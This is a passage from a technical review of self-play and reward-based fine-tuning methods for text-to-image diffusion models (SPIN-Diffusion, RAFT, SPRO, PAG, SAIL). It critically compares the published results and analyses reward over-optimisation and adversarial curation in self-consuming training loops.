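Yuan and colleagues also tested the effect of updating the opponent. They continued training the model from the end of the first round in two separate runs. One kept the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the opponent and source of losing images, and the other switched to the newly trained model. PickScore, HPS and the average score fell with the old opponent, while the scores improved with the new one. This is good evidence for the self-play part of the method, and it fits the general problem with off-policy data. The generator had already learned to avoid the original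 model's mistakes, so more examples of them were of little use.

The third round added only 0.05 points of PickScore and 0.01 of the aesthetic score. For this round, Yuan and colleagues cut the learning rate to one four-hundredth of its earlier value and trained for only 200 steps. They chose these settings based on results on validation prompts and suggest that later rounds benefit from more cautious updates. Updates this small could hardly have changed the generator much, so the small gains are weak evidence that the loop was approaching its stopping point.

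### The claim to beat RLHF

According to the abstract, SPIN-Diffusion "exceeds the performance of RLHF-based methods across all metrics" by the second round. The NeurIPS version repeats this claim and reports the same main results as the first preprint. The comparison is only with DPO, not with reward-model methods such as DDPO or DRaFT.

The claim is also slightly wrong about DPO. In the second round, SPIN-Diffusion had an HPS of 0.2751, just below the retrained DPO model's 0.2753. The difference is tiny, but SPIN-Diffusion did not lead on all metrics until the third round.

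Yuan and colleagues also report how often the SPIN-Diffusion image scored higher than the retrained DPO model's image for the same prompt.

| Scorer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 35.6% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| ImageReward | 40.6% | 52.6% | 55.8% |
| PickScore | 37.2% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| LAION aesthetic | 74.8% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Average of the four | 47.4% | 68.2% | 70.2% |

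With 500 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the second-round results on HPS and ImageReward can't be distinguished from a tie. By the third round the method is ahead on every scorer, but its lead is very large only on the aesthetic predictor.

That predictor did about as well as chance in Yuan and colleagues' test against human choices. On PickScore, the most accurate of the four predictors in that test, the third round of SPIN-Diffusion leads the retrained DPO model by 0.12 points. If these points are on the scale PickScore uses for its predictions, people should choose the SPIN-Diffusion image about 53 times in 100.

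The overall win rate of 70.2% does not show this, because it depends on an average of scores with very different ranges. HPS varies by only 0.006 across all seven models, while the aesthetic score varies by 0.48. The third round leads by 0.137 in the average, and the aesthetic predictor accounts for 65% of that lead, PickScore for 21%, ImageReward for 14% and HPS for about 0.1%. A method could therefore become much worse on HPS with almost no effect on its average.

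The same average also determined which of each model's five images per prompt counted, and this selection can raise scores substantially. Liang, Yuan and colleagues, who developed SPO, measured a PickScore of 20.53 for the untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 21.20 here. If the two tests are otherwise comparable, picking the best of five images raised PickScore by 0.67, nearly as much as the 0.80 gained from three rounds of training. This need not favour SPIN-Diffusion, since every model had the same number of attempts, but the table reports scores for each model's best images rather than its typical ones.

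The results are less favourable on two other prompt sets. PartiPrompts has about 1,630 prompts that cover many subjects and levels of difficulty, and the HPSv2 test set has 3,200.

| Prompts | Scorer | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO, public model | SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartiPrompts | HPS | 0.2814 | 0.2815 | 0.2813 |
| PartiPrompts | LAION aesthetic | 5.86 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
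| PartiPrompts | ImageReward | 1.156 | 1.150 | 1.089 |
| PartiPrompts | PickScore | 21.97 | 22.27 | 22.34 |
| HPSv2 | HPS | 0.2846 | 0.2843 | 0.2849 |
| HPSv2 | LAION aesthetic | 6.04 | 6.03 | 6.34 |
| HPSv2 | ImageReward | 1.155 | 1.139 | 1.129 |
| HPSv2 | PickScore | 21.85 | 22.30 | 22.34 |

Yuan and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that SPIN-Diffusion outperforms all the baselines on all four scorers in both collections. Supervised fine-tuning and the public DPO model each score higher than SPIN-Diffusion on ImageReward in both collections, and very slightly higher on HPS on PartiPrompts. These results omit the retrained DPO model, which was the stronger of the two DPO models on Pick-a-Pic.

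ImageReward is the only one of the four scorers not built on CLIP, so its errors are the most likely to differ from the others'. In the published version, a supervised model trained with LoRA scored higher on ImageReward for the Pick-a-Pic prompts (1.139) than the third round of SPIN-Diffusion (1.124), which further weakens the case for self-play. The advantage of self-play is therefore consistent on the aesthetic predictor and PickScore, but not on ImageReward.

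The published version adds more sample images, including some with different random seeds, but no human evaluation. The researchers confirm in the conference checklist that it has no error bars either. They consider the visible improvement in the sample images clearer than the improvement in the scores, but they are judging images they selected themselves.

### Learning from better generators

Part of the gain may also come from the source of the target images. The winning images in Pick-a-Pic came from Dreamlike and a test version of SDXL, so training an older model to match them is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of a better one. This would probably improve the older model somewhat even if the images had no human labels.

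Distillation alone cannot explain why SPIN-Diffusion has a higher PickScore than supervised fine-tuning, which used the same images. It could still explain much of the improvement over the original model, and it could affect the comparison with DPO. In Pick-a-Pic, the losing image, like the winning one, usually comes from a better generator than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so DPO pushes the model away from some pictures that are better than its own, whereas SPIN-Diffusion pushes it away only from its own pictures. Yuan and colleagues trained only on the winning images. Training instead on the losing images, or on a random image from each pair, would show how much of the gain depends on human choices.

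In these experiments, the method therefore still depends partly on human preference data. SPIN-Diffusion never uses the losing images, but people chose the winning ones from pairs. A developer could instead use a collection of good photographs or illustrations, which would require no comparisons. Yuan and colleagues also suggest selecting the target images with a reward model, but that model's errors would then become part of the target.

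Yuan and colleagues also trained DPO for fewer steps, 350 compared with 750 over the three rounds of self-play. In a separate analysis, they report that DPO was still improving after more than 800,000 training examples. A longer DPO run might have reduced the PickScore gap of 0.12 points, but no one has tested this directly.

### An independent comparison

Yin, Zhang and Zhang ran a small outside test in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models using Human Utility Optimization and Low-Rank Adaptation*, a Stanford course report that has not been peer reviewed. They compared four training losses on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using LoRA throughout and training each model for 10,000 steps on an art collection. They used aesthetic scores supplied with the images in place of human labels.

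The binary loss is computed on single images labelled good or bad. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses the same kind of label but maximises an estimate of how useful people would find the image. In the table, the figures after ± are standard deviations. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method | Training signal | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 21.25 ± 0.88 | 19.80 ± 2.54 |
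| Binary loss | Single images, good or bad | 20.74 ± 0.86 | 19.59 ± 2.56 |
| DPO | Pairs of images | 21.34 ± 1.14 | 19.82 ± 2.57 |
| KTO | Single images, good or bad | 21.80 ± 1.27 | 19.76 ± 2.55 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | Comparison with a frozen earlier copy | 21.95 ± 1.30 | 19.65 ± 2.63 |

SPIN-Diffusion has the highest PickScore, but the evidence is weak. Yin and colleagues list only ten example prompts from their test. If the test used only these ten, with one image each, the standard error of SPIN-Diffusion's average would be about 0.4. Its lead of 0.15 over KTO could then easily be due to chance, and its lead of 0.61 over DPO would be uncertain. The researchers had planned a human study with 1,000 comparisons but had not carried it out.

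The DPO result may also reflect poor settings. Yin and colleagues tried $\beta$ between 0.8 and 1, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 2,000 for the version of the loss based on denoising errors. These errors differ by very small amounts, so unless the two groups scale them differently, a value near 1 would give every pair almost the same weight throughout training. The loss would then keep pushing the generator away from losing images that it already ranked below the winners.

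It is also unclear whether the self-play procedure was the same. Yin and colleagues describe generating pairs by comparing the current model with a frozen copy, then applying the DPO loss to those pairs. They do not mention using images from a fixed set as the winners, which give SPIN-Diffusion its target and stopping point. Without those images, the procedure would need another way to determine which image in a pair was better.

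The binary loss uses the negative of the denoising error as the score for "good", so training can always reduce the loss on a bad image by making that error larger. It has no reference model to compare the error with. DPO and SPIN-Diffusion also increase the error on losing images, but they measure the change from a reference model and reduce the weight as the gap grows. This difference may explain why the binary loss left the model worse than before training.

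### Changing the opponent

SPIN-Diffusion assumes that an image from the training set is always better than one from the generator. This is usually true at first, but as the generator improves, more of its images are at least as good as the target image for the same prompt. The loss then pushes the generator away from good images. In theory these errors balance out across the whole distribution, but in a finite batch they add noise.

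One response is to choose the losing images more carefully. *DesignDiffusion* (2025) trains a generator for posters and other designs that contain text. After a first stage of fine-tuning, the generator produces several images for each prompt. A multimodal model reads the text in them, and the image with the worst text becomes the loser, with the real design as the winner. This makes the label much more reliable, at least for text, but it again requires an outside model to judge the images. It also removes the stopping point in the second theorem. Even if the generator matched the real designs perfectly, its worst image out of several would still tend to be worse than a typical design, so training would keep changing the generator.

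Self-Sampling Preference Optimization (SSPO, formerly SePPO) instead draws the opponent from all earlier checkpoints of the generator. This checkpoint is the reference model and generates the losing images, while the winning images still come from a supervised fine-tuning set. SPIN-Diffusion always uses the latest copy, and a related method called DITTO always uses the original model. An older copy is more likely to produce an image that really is worse, but the current generator may have already stopped making the same mistakes. Drawing from all the checkpoints is a compromise between these problems. It also means that if the generator alternated between two states, as it did in the two-image example, it would face older opponents again.

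Researchers have also worked on the stability of the language-model version, including in *SPACE* (2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026).

For newer image generators, the limit set by the quality of the target images is probably a bigger obstacle than stability. *Self-NPO* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for that limit, and notes that most of their results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and not for stronger models such as SDXL. Self-NPO is a competing method that needs no target images, so its developers benefit from the criticism, but the theory supports it. The winning images in Pick-a-Pic were a useful target for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because better models had made them. A current generator trained on them would learn to imitate images that are probably worse than its own, so its developers would first need to find a better collection.

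## Self-play by generating, scoring and keeping the best

SPIN-Diffusion needs a set of good images and stops improving once the generator matches them. A developer who has a reward model but no such set can train the generator on its own images. The generator produces many images for each prompt, the fixed reward model scores them, and the best ones become the training data for the next round. This method has no opponent, and the reward model determines what kinds of images the generator learns to produce.

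### RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, set out a simple form of this loop, which they call reward-ranked fine-tuning. Each round has three steps:

1. The current generator produces $K$ outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring output for each prompt.
3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the generator on the outputs that remain.

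The rounds continue until the reward levels off. Dong and colleagues present this loop as a way of doing RLHF. It is RLHF in the narrow sense if the reward model was fitted to human choices. Later work calls a very similar loop self-play.

Keeping the best of $K$ images is strong selection. Suppose 10% of a generator's images for some prompt score above a certain level. The best of 8 images will exceed that level 57% of the time, and the best of 32 will do so 97% of the time. If the generator learned to imitate the selected images perfectly, two rounds with $K=8$ would raise the share above that level from 10% to 99.9%.

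Within a single round, increasing $K$ soon brings smaller gains. If all rewards lie within a range of width $B$, the best of $K$ outputs scores on average at most $B\sqrt{(\log K)/2}$ more than a typical output. Quadrupling $K$ from 8 to 32 raises this limit by only 29%. Dong and colleagues therefore repeat the selection over several rounds.

The main experiment in the RAFT paper compared RAFT with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. It used LLaMA-7B, a language model, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons of chatbot answers. Perplexity here measures how badly a model predicts answers that people preferred, so lower is better.

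| Model | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (starting model) | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, $K=8$ | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, $K=32$ | 2.294 | 4.031 |

With $K=8$, RAFT roughly matches the better PPO run on reward and has clearly lower perplexity. With $K=32$, it does better on both. Seven people compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RAFT with $K=32$ to the first PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They preferred it to the second, which had the higher reward, by 44 to 32, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

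RAFT was also faster than PPO. It took 5 hours with $K=8$ and about 7 hours with $K=32$, although $K=32$ needed fewer rounds. The fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. PPO also had to hold four models in memory at once, whereas RAFT can load them one at a time.

A model trained with RAFT still scores well below the best outputs it learns to imitate. Before training, the best of 32 answers from the starting model had an average reward of 3.43, but the model trained with $K=32$ averages only 2.294. A developer able to generate 32 answers to every request would therefore get a higher reward by using the starting model and choosing the best answer each time. RAFT's advantage is that it needs the extra samples only during training.

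A model can also be trained on another model's outputs. Dong and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B on its own best answers, which raised its reward from −1.23 to 0.210, while training it on LLaMA-7B's best answers raised the reward to 0.739. Some of the apparent self-improvement in such loops can therefore come from selection alone, and a better source of samples may improve the result further.

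For images, Dong and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels. The model had been trained at this size early on but had since largely lost the ability to generate images at that resolution. The prompts were ten object names, such as "airplane" and "cat", and the LAION aesthetic predictor supplied the reward. The aesthetic score rose from 4.63 to 6.14, and the CLIP score for matching the prompt rose from 23.4 to 27.3. The CLIP gain is better evidence because the aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt.

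RAFT took 8.4 minutes to train on one graphics card, compared with 415 minutes for DDPO. But the task was easy, since the generator only had to recover a lost skill. Other experiments give less support for training on good images alone. Reward-weighted regression, a similar method, did worse than DDPO, and DiffusionNFT collapsed without the low-scoring images. With $K=32$, RAFT discards 31 of every 32 outputs, along with any information they contain about what to avoid.

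### SPRO: selecting prompts as well as images

Jha and colleagues extended the loop to the prompts with Self-Play Reward Optimization (SPRO), which has three stages. In SPRO-Prompt, a vision-language model called the Guider learns to write varied prompts that lead to high-scoring images. SPRO-Image then fine-tunes the diffusion model on high-scoring images made from those prompts. SPRO-Multimodal combines the two, so the system learns to improve both the prompt and the image.

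The rewards are PickScore, the LAION aesthetic score and EngageNet's prediction of likes. Jha and colleagues report that the Guider learned to write prompts in ways people rarely do, emphasising visual harmony to raise the aesthetic score and using shadow cues to raise predicted engagement. They also report that its prompts worked with other diffusion models, including closed ones. A prompt writer can transfer like this because it outputs only text, whereas fine-tuning improves a single generator.

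The abstract reports an average improvement of 30% across the preference objectives, but doesn't give a baseline, the number of rounds or any human evaluation. Percentages are also a poor way to describe gains on some of these scores. PickScore's zero point is arbitrary, so a one-point gain from 20 is 5%, but it would be 10% if every score were ten points lower.

SPRO's three scorers provide external supervision throughout, and all of them learned from people's choices, ratings or likes. SPRO is therefore RLHF with a trained prompt writer, by the standard that Black and colleagues applied to their own aesthetic training. Jha and colleagues call SPRO "annotation-free" and say that it eliminates the need for external supervision, but it only spares developers from collecting new labels.

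### Training only the prompt writer

A developer can also train the model that writes the prompts and leave the image generator unchanged. This works even when the generator's weights are not public, but it can only produce images that the generator could already make from some wording of the request.

Promptist, an early method of this kind, trains a language model with reinforcement learning to expand a user's short prompt. Its reward has two parts. One is the increase in the LAION aesthetic score compared with an image from the original prompt. The other is a penalty for images that no longer match the user's words:

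$$\min(20 \times \text{CLIP similarity} - 5.6,\; 0)$$

When the similarity is 0.28 or higher, the penalty is zero and only the aesthetic score matters. A KL term keeps the prompts close to ordinary language.

*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Promptist tends to add similar endings to different prompts. In the extreme case, it does little more than append a fixed phrase. The choice of reward probably contributes to this, because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt. A phrase that makes one picture more attractive may therefore raise the score of many others.

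Their own method, PAG, trains the language model to write each prompt $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$R(x,y) = p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the user's original prompt. This is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective that Promptist already uses. In theory, then, both methods should produce the same varied prompts, and the lack of variety is at least partly a failure of training to reach the ideal solution.

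PAG uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which trains a model to sample outputs in proportion to a reward. In the simplest version, the loss for one prompt is

$$\big(\log Z + \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log R(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $Z$ is a learned estimate of the sum of $R$ over all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only if the model's probabilities are proportional to $R$. Minimising the loss therefore lowers the probability of a high-reward prompt that the model already generates too often, whereas plain reward maximisation would keep raising it.

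When Yun and colleagues applied the new objective directly, the prompts still became more alike as training went on. The share of dormant neurons, those with very low activity compared with the rest of their layer, also rose. Yun and colleagues argue that this left the network less able to learn new kinds of prompt. The two trends could also share a cause, such as the reward arriving only once the whole prompt is finished, which they identify as a second problem.

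PAG therefore makes three changes. It periodically resets the last layer of the network that estimates the flow, but not the prompt writer. It draws about half of its training prompts from a store of earlier ones, favouring those with high rewards. It gives unfinished prompts an intermediate reward, the probability the original language model assigns to them, so the prompt writer gets feedback on each word. Yun and colleagues report that PAG then produced effective, varied prompts that worked with several image generators.

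SPRO and PAG use fixed models to score images. *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one vision-language model both to write prompts and to judge the results. The model writes several versions of a user's prompt, and an unchanged Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns each into an image. The model then scores the images for attractiveness, likely human preference and match to the original request. The prompts behind the best and worst images form a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model runs the next round. The model also rates its own written judgements, which provide more pairs to train it as a judge.

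The model starts with a good deal of outside help, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as self-play "without any external sources or models". Their description may fit the later rounds, apart from the image generator. But the model first learns from 104,487 pairs of plain and rewritten prompts, and from a larger model's judgements of images, some of them from Pick-a-Pic. The researchers gave this larger model, VILA-40B, a hint about the correct answer and kept only the responses that agreed with it, so human preferences shape the judge before it begins to train itself.

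### Where repeated selection leads

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a generator trains repeatedly on selected samples of its own output. The selection rule is softer than RAFT's. The generator produces $K$ images, and the program chooses one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. With two images, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

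Assume that the next generator learns the distribution of selected images perfectly. As $K$ becomes very large, the average of $e^r$ over the group approaches its average over all the generator's images, and the new distribution becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}$$

Each round multiplies the probability of an image by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so after $t$ rounds the distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. The ideal solution for RLHF is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so $t$ rounds of selection give the same result as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Ferbach and colleagues call this connection surprising, because no step in the loop contains a KL penalty or maximises the reward directly.

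More rounds therefore have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. One round corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and ten rounds to $\beta = 0.1$, so a developer who keeps training until the reward stops rising is gradually removing the penalty. A small $K$ slows this down, because no image can become more than $K$ times as likely in a single round. RAFT's stricter rule of always keeping the top scorer has no such equivalence, and with a very large $K$ it would leave only the highest-scoring images after one round.

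The same formula shows how any property of the images changes. If $v(x)$ is some quantity, such as brightness or how much people really like the image, its average changes over one round by

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[v] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(v,\,e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}$$

The covariance is positive if $v$ tends to be high where $e^r$ is high. Selection therefore increases any property that correlates with a high score in the generator's current images, whether or not anyone intended it.

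When $v$ is $e^r$ itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. The average of $e^r$ therefore rises as long as images differ in reward, and it rises faster when they differ more. For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting generator can reach. They also prove that the average approaches this maximum and that the variance shrinks to zero. If the starting generator has some chance of producing images with exactly the highest reward, only those images remain in the end, in their original proportions. Variety survives only among images that the scorer rates equally, and a learned scorer rarely gives two different pictures exactly the same score.

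They illustrated this with a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. Although this reward did not specify a preferred class, the proportions of the ten classes steadily diverged. The classifier was probably more confident about some classes than others, and the loop amplified that difference. These tests used tiny images and a classifier in place of human taste, but the mechanism does not depend on either.

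### An example with three types of image

Selection can improve images at first and then make them worse, even though the scorer never changes. An invented example has three types of image. Type A is plain. Type B is better than A, and the scorer correctly gives it a higher reward. Type C is worse than both, but the scorer gives it the highest reward, perhaps because of its strong colours.

| Type | Starting share | Reward | True value |
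|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

In each round, the share of each type is multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}}$, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

| Round | Equivalent $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
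| 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.63 | −0.30 |

In the first round, B mostly replaces A, so the reward and the true value rise together. By the third round, little of A is left, and C increasingly replaces B. The mean true value peaks in the second round and then falls below its starting level, while the mean reward rises throughout.

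This can't be seen from the reward, which rises by 0.29, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.31 in the four rounds. The round that does the first serious damage raises it as much as the round before. In terms of the covariance formula, reward and true value are positively correlated while most images are A or B, but negatively correlated once C is common enough.

Inspecting the starting generator might not reveal the problem either. If C makes up 1% of its images, someone who looked at 50 would have about a 60% chance of seeing no C at all. A scorer could pass an accuracy test on typical images and still be wrong about the few that selection will make more common. Researchers have measured this kind of over-optimisation in real generators.

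Choosing from smaller groups only delays the decline. With $K=2$, the mean reward after the first round would be 0.42 instead of 0.60, but C would still take over eventually. The practical remedy is to stop at the right time, which requires some measure of the true value, such as people's ratings of images from each round.

### Mixing in original images

Another way to limit the drift is to keep some original data in every round. Ferbach and colleagues studied a mixture with one part reference images to $\lambda$ parts selected images. The reference images can be real ones or samples from the starting generator. They prove that the average of $e^r$ then stays above its starting level. They also prove that, if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$,

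$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big)$$

The bound holds because selection can multiply an image's probability by at most $K$ in each round, and the reference images then dilute that increase. If the selected share is small enough, this dilution keeps every image at most $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$ times as likely as it was in the reference distribution.

The condition is demanding because selected images must make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. With four images per group, the limit is 25%, and at 20% the KL divergence cannot exceed 1.39. With 32 per group, the selected share would have to stay below about 3%, which would leave little room for improvement. Above the limit, the reference images may still help, but this theorem does not guarantee how much.

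In the three-type example with very large $K$, the outcome depends on how much of each round's training data comes from the starting generator. If half does, the shares settle at about 40% A, 23% B and 37% C, and the mean true value falls from 0.28 at the start to −0.14. If 80% does, C settles at only 4% and the mean true value at 0.29. This avoids the decline but also gives up nearly all of the improvement that two rounds of pure selection would have brought.

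In the CIFAR-10 test with classifier confidence as the reward, Ferbach and colleagues used two real images for every selected image. The ten classes stayed in roughly equal proportions, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### When some of the selection is hostile

Developers can also run this loop without planning to. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users choose which to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset consists of these enlarged images. If developers train new generators on such collections, users' choices act as the reward. Ferbach and colleagues warn that this could cause future models to lose variety.

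Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, asked what happens if some of the people choosing are trying to do harm, for example on behalf of a competitor. Suppose a share $\phi$ of the choices follows a hostile reward $\tilde r$ and the rest follow the users' real reward $r$. For very large $K$, the average of $e^r$ changes over one round by

$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}[e^r]} \;+\; \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^r,\,e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

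The honest choices always raise the average. If the hostile reward is positively correlated with the real one, the other choices raise it too, and Wei and Zhang show that the generator still ends up with what users prefer. If the correlation is negative, the other choices lower the average and this result is no longer guaranteed. Careless or eccentric users are therefore less dangerous than their number suggests, as long as their choices broadly agree with everyone else's.

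The formula also applies to scorers that are merely wrong. In the three-type example, the learned scorer makes every choice, so the formula has no term for honest choices to offset the scorer's errors once its scores become negatively correlated with the true value.

Wei and Zhang tested the theory on CIFAR-10 by ranking the ten classes and assigning rewards from 10 for the most preferred to 1 for the least. The model generated 50,000 images in each round and retrained on 25,000. When unaltered preference labels guided the selection, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class. When a targeted attack reversed 20% of the labels, the model moved towards the three least preferred classes. Reversing 20% at random had a weaker effect. The average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, and results differed considerably between runs.

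The damage built up over several rounds. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the attacks. A generator that drew all ten classes equally often would score 5.5, so one round of attack mostly cancelled the improvement but probably left the generator not much worse than at the start. Image quality did not decline significantly over the rounds, so a check for blurred or distorted pictures could miss the attack.

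Wei and Zhang also mixed real images into the attacked training data in several proportions. This brought the classes closer to their shares in the real data but did not move the generator towards the classes users preferred. Real images can limit how far a generator drifts, but they contain no information about which generated images people like.

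## Self-play in which the generator or a co-trained critic is the judge

A fixed scorer keeps its errors throughout training, and repeated selection amplifies them. Some methods instead use a judge that changes along with the generator. In most of them, the generator scores its own images, while others use a critic trained alongside it.

### How a generator can score images

DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, can also serve as a judge. With denoising errors in place of probabilities, it is roughly

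$$r \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2\Big)$$

To score a finished picture, the program adds noise to it and has both the tuned generator and the reference model predict that noise. The picture gets a high score if the tuned generator's error is lower. A single score depends heavily on the noise added, so He and colleagues average over ten random draws of noise and step number.

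Subtracting the reference model's error corrects for how hard a picture is to denoise. Suppose the tuned generator has an error of 0.21 on a detailed street scene and the reference model has an error of 0.24, while both have an error of 0.10 on a plain blue sky. The street scene gets the higher implicit reward, even though the sky is easier to denoise.

If the two models are identical, every image has an implicit reward of zero, so a generator needs some preference training before it can judge images this way.

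### SAIL: a small set of human labels and a self-labelling loop

In SAIL, He and colleagues first train the generator with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 pairs, about 6% of the usable pairs in the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Each round then has four steps:

1. The generator makes eight images for each new prompt.
2. The program ranks them by implicit reward, using a fixed reference model, and pairs the best with the worst.
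3. It mixes these pairs with some of the original human-labelled ones, at a ratio of human to generated pairs of 0.25.
4. DPO trains the generator on the mixture, with the current generator as the new reference model.

Because the last step changes the reference model, the generator keeps changing in each new round. The judge already scores the winner of each new pair higher, but relative to the new reference model the generator initially favours neither image. Training therefore pushes it further in the same direction.

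The table gives the scores on the 500 Pick-a-Pic validation prompts. MaPO is a variant of DPO that does without a reference model.

| Base model | Method | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | – | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| SD 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.8 million | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| SD 1.5 | SPO | 0.8 million | 21.20 | 0.158 | 5.68 | 26.75 |
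| SD 1.5 | SAIL, human pairs only | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SD 1.5 | SAIL, round 1 | 50,000 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| SD 1.5 | SAIL, round 2 | 50,000 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| SD 1.5 | SAIL, round 3 | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| SDXL | None | – | 22.13 | 0.689 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.8 million | 22.59 | 0.934 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
| SDXL | MaPO | 0.8 million | 22.24 | 0.823 | 6.16 | 27.05 |
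| SDXL | SAIL, round 2 | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 6.16 | 27.32 |

He and colleagues write that SAIL "consistently outperforms state-of-the-art methods", which is too strong. Diffusion-DPO has a higher PickScore than SAIL on both base models, though SAIL beats it on the other three scorers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO leads on PickScore and the aesthetic predictor and ties on HPSv2.

SAIL and Diffusion-DPO differ only slightly. Diffusion-DPO leads by 0.07 on PickScore, so people should choose its image about 52 times in 100. SAIL is slightly ahead on ImageReward, the more independent check.

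On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 50,000 human pairs account for 0.18 of SAIL's 0.38-point rise in PickScore and about a third of its rise in ImageReward. The rest comes from pairs that the generator labelled itself. On PartiPrompts, however, both scores fell slightly in the last round, so the loop may have been running out of useful signal.

Starting with a better judge seems to help. He and colleagues also ran two rounds from the public Diffusion-DPO model, which was trained on all the human pairs. The ImageReward score rose by 0.22, from 0.206 to 0.430, compared with 0.10 over the first two rounds of the run that started from the smaller set. The two runs used prompts from different collections, which may explain some of the difference.

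In another test, the LAION aesthetic predictor replaced the generator as the judge for one round. The aesthetic score rose more than with self-judging (5.53 against 5.46), but ImageReward rose less and HPSv2 fell slightly below its starting level. The generator's implicit reward is learned from people's overall preferences between images, so it should cover more than attractiveness.

Removing the human pairs from the mixture weakened the second round:

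| SD 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Round 2 with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2 without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

He and colleagues call this a significant drop, but only PickScore fell below its level after round 1. More worryingly, they also found that without the human pairs, images from different random seeds became similar and the generator became less accurate as a judge. Its implicit reward for its own images rose artificially, so a developer who watched only that reward would have seen steady improvement.

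### Making the losing image by a rule

Self-supervised DPO needs no learned judge because it deliberately makes one image of each pair worse. *SUDO* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes an image and its prompt from an ordinary training set and treats the image as the winner. The loser is another image picked at random from the set, which may be a good picture but almost never matches the prompt. Half of the loss is Diffusion-DPO on this pair, and the other half is ordinary denoising on the winner.

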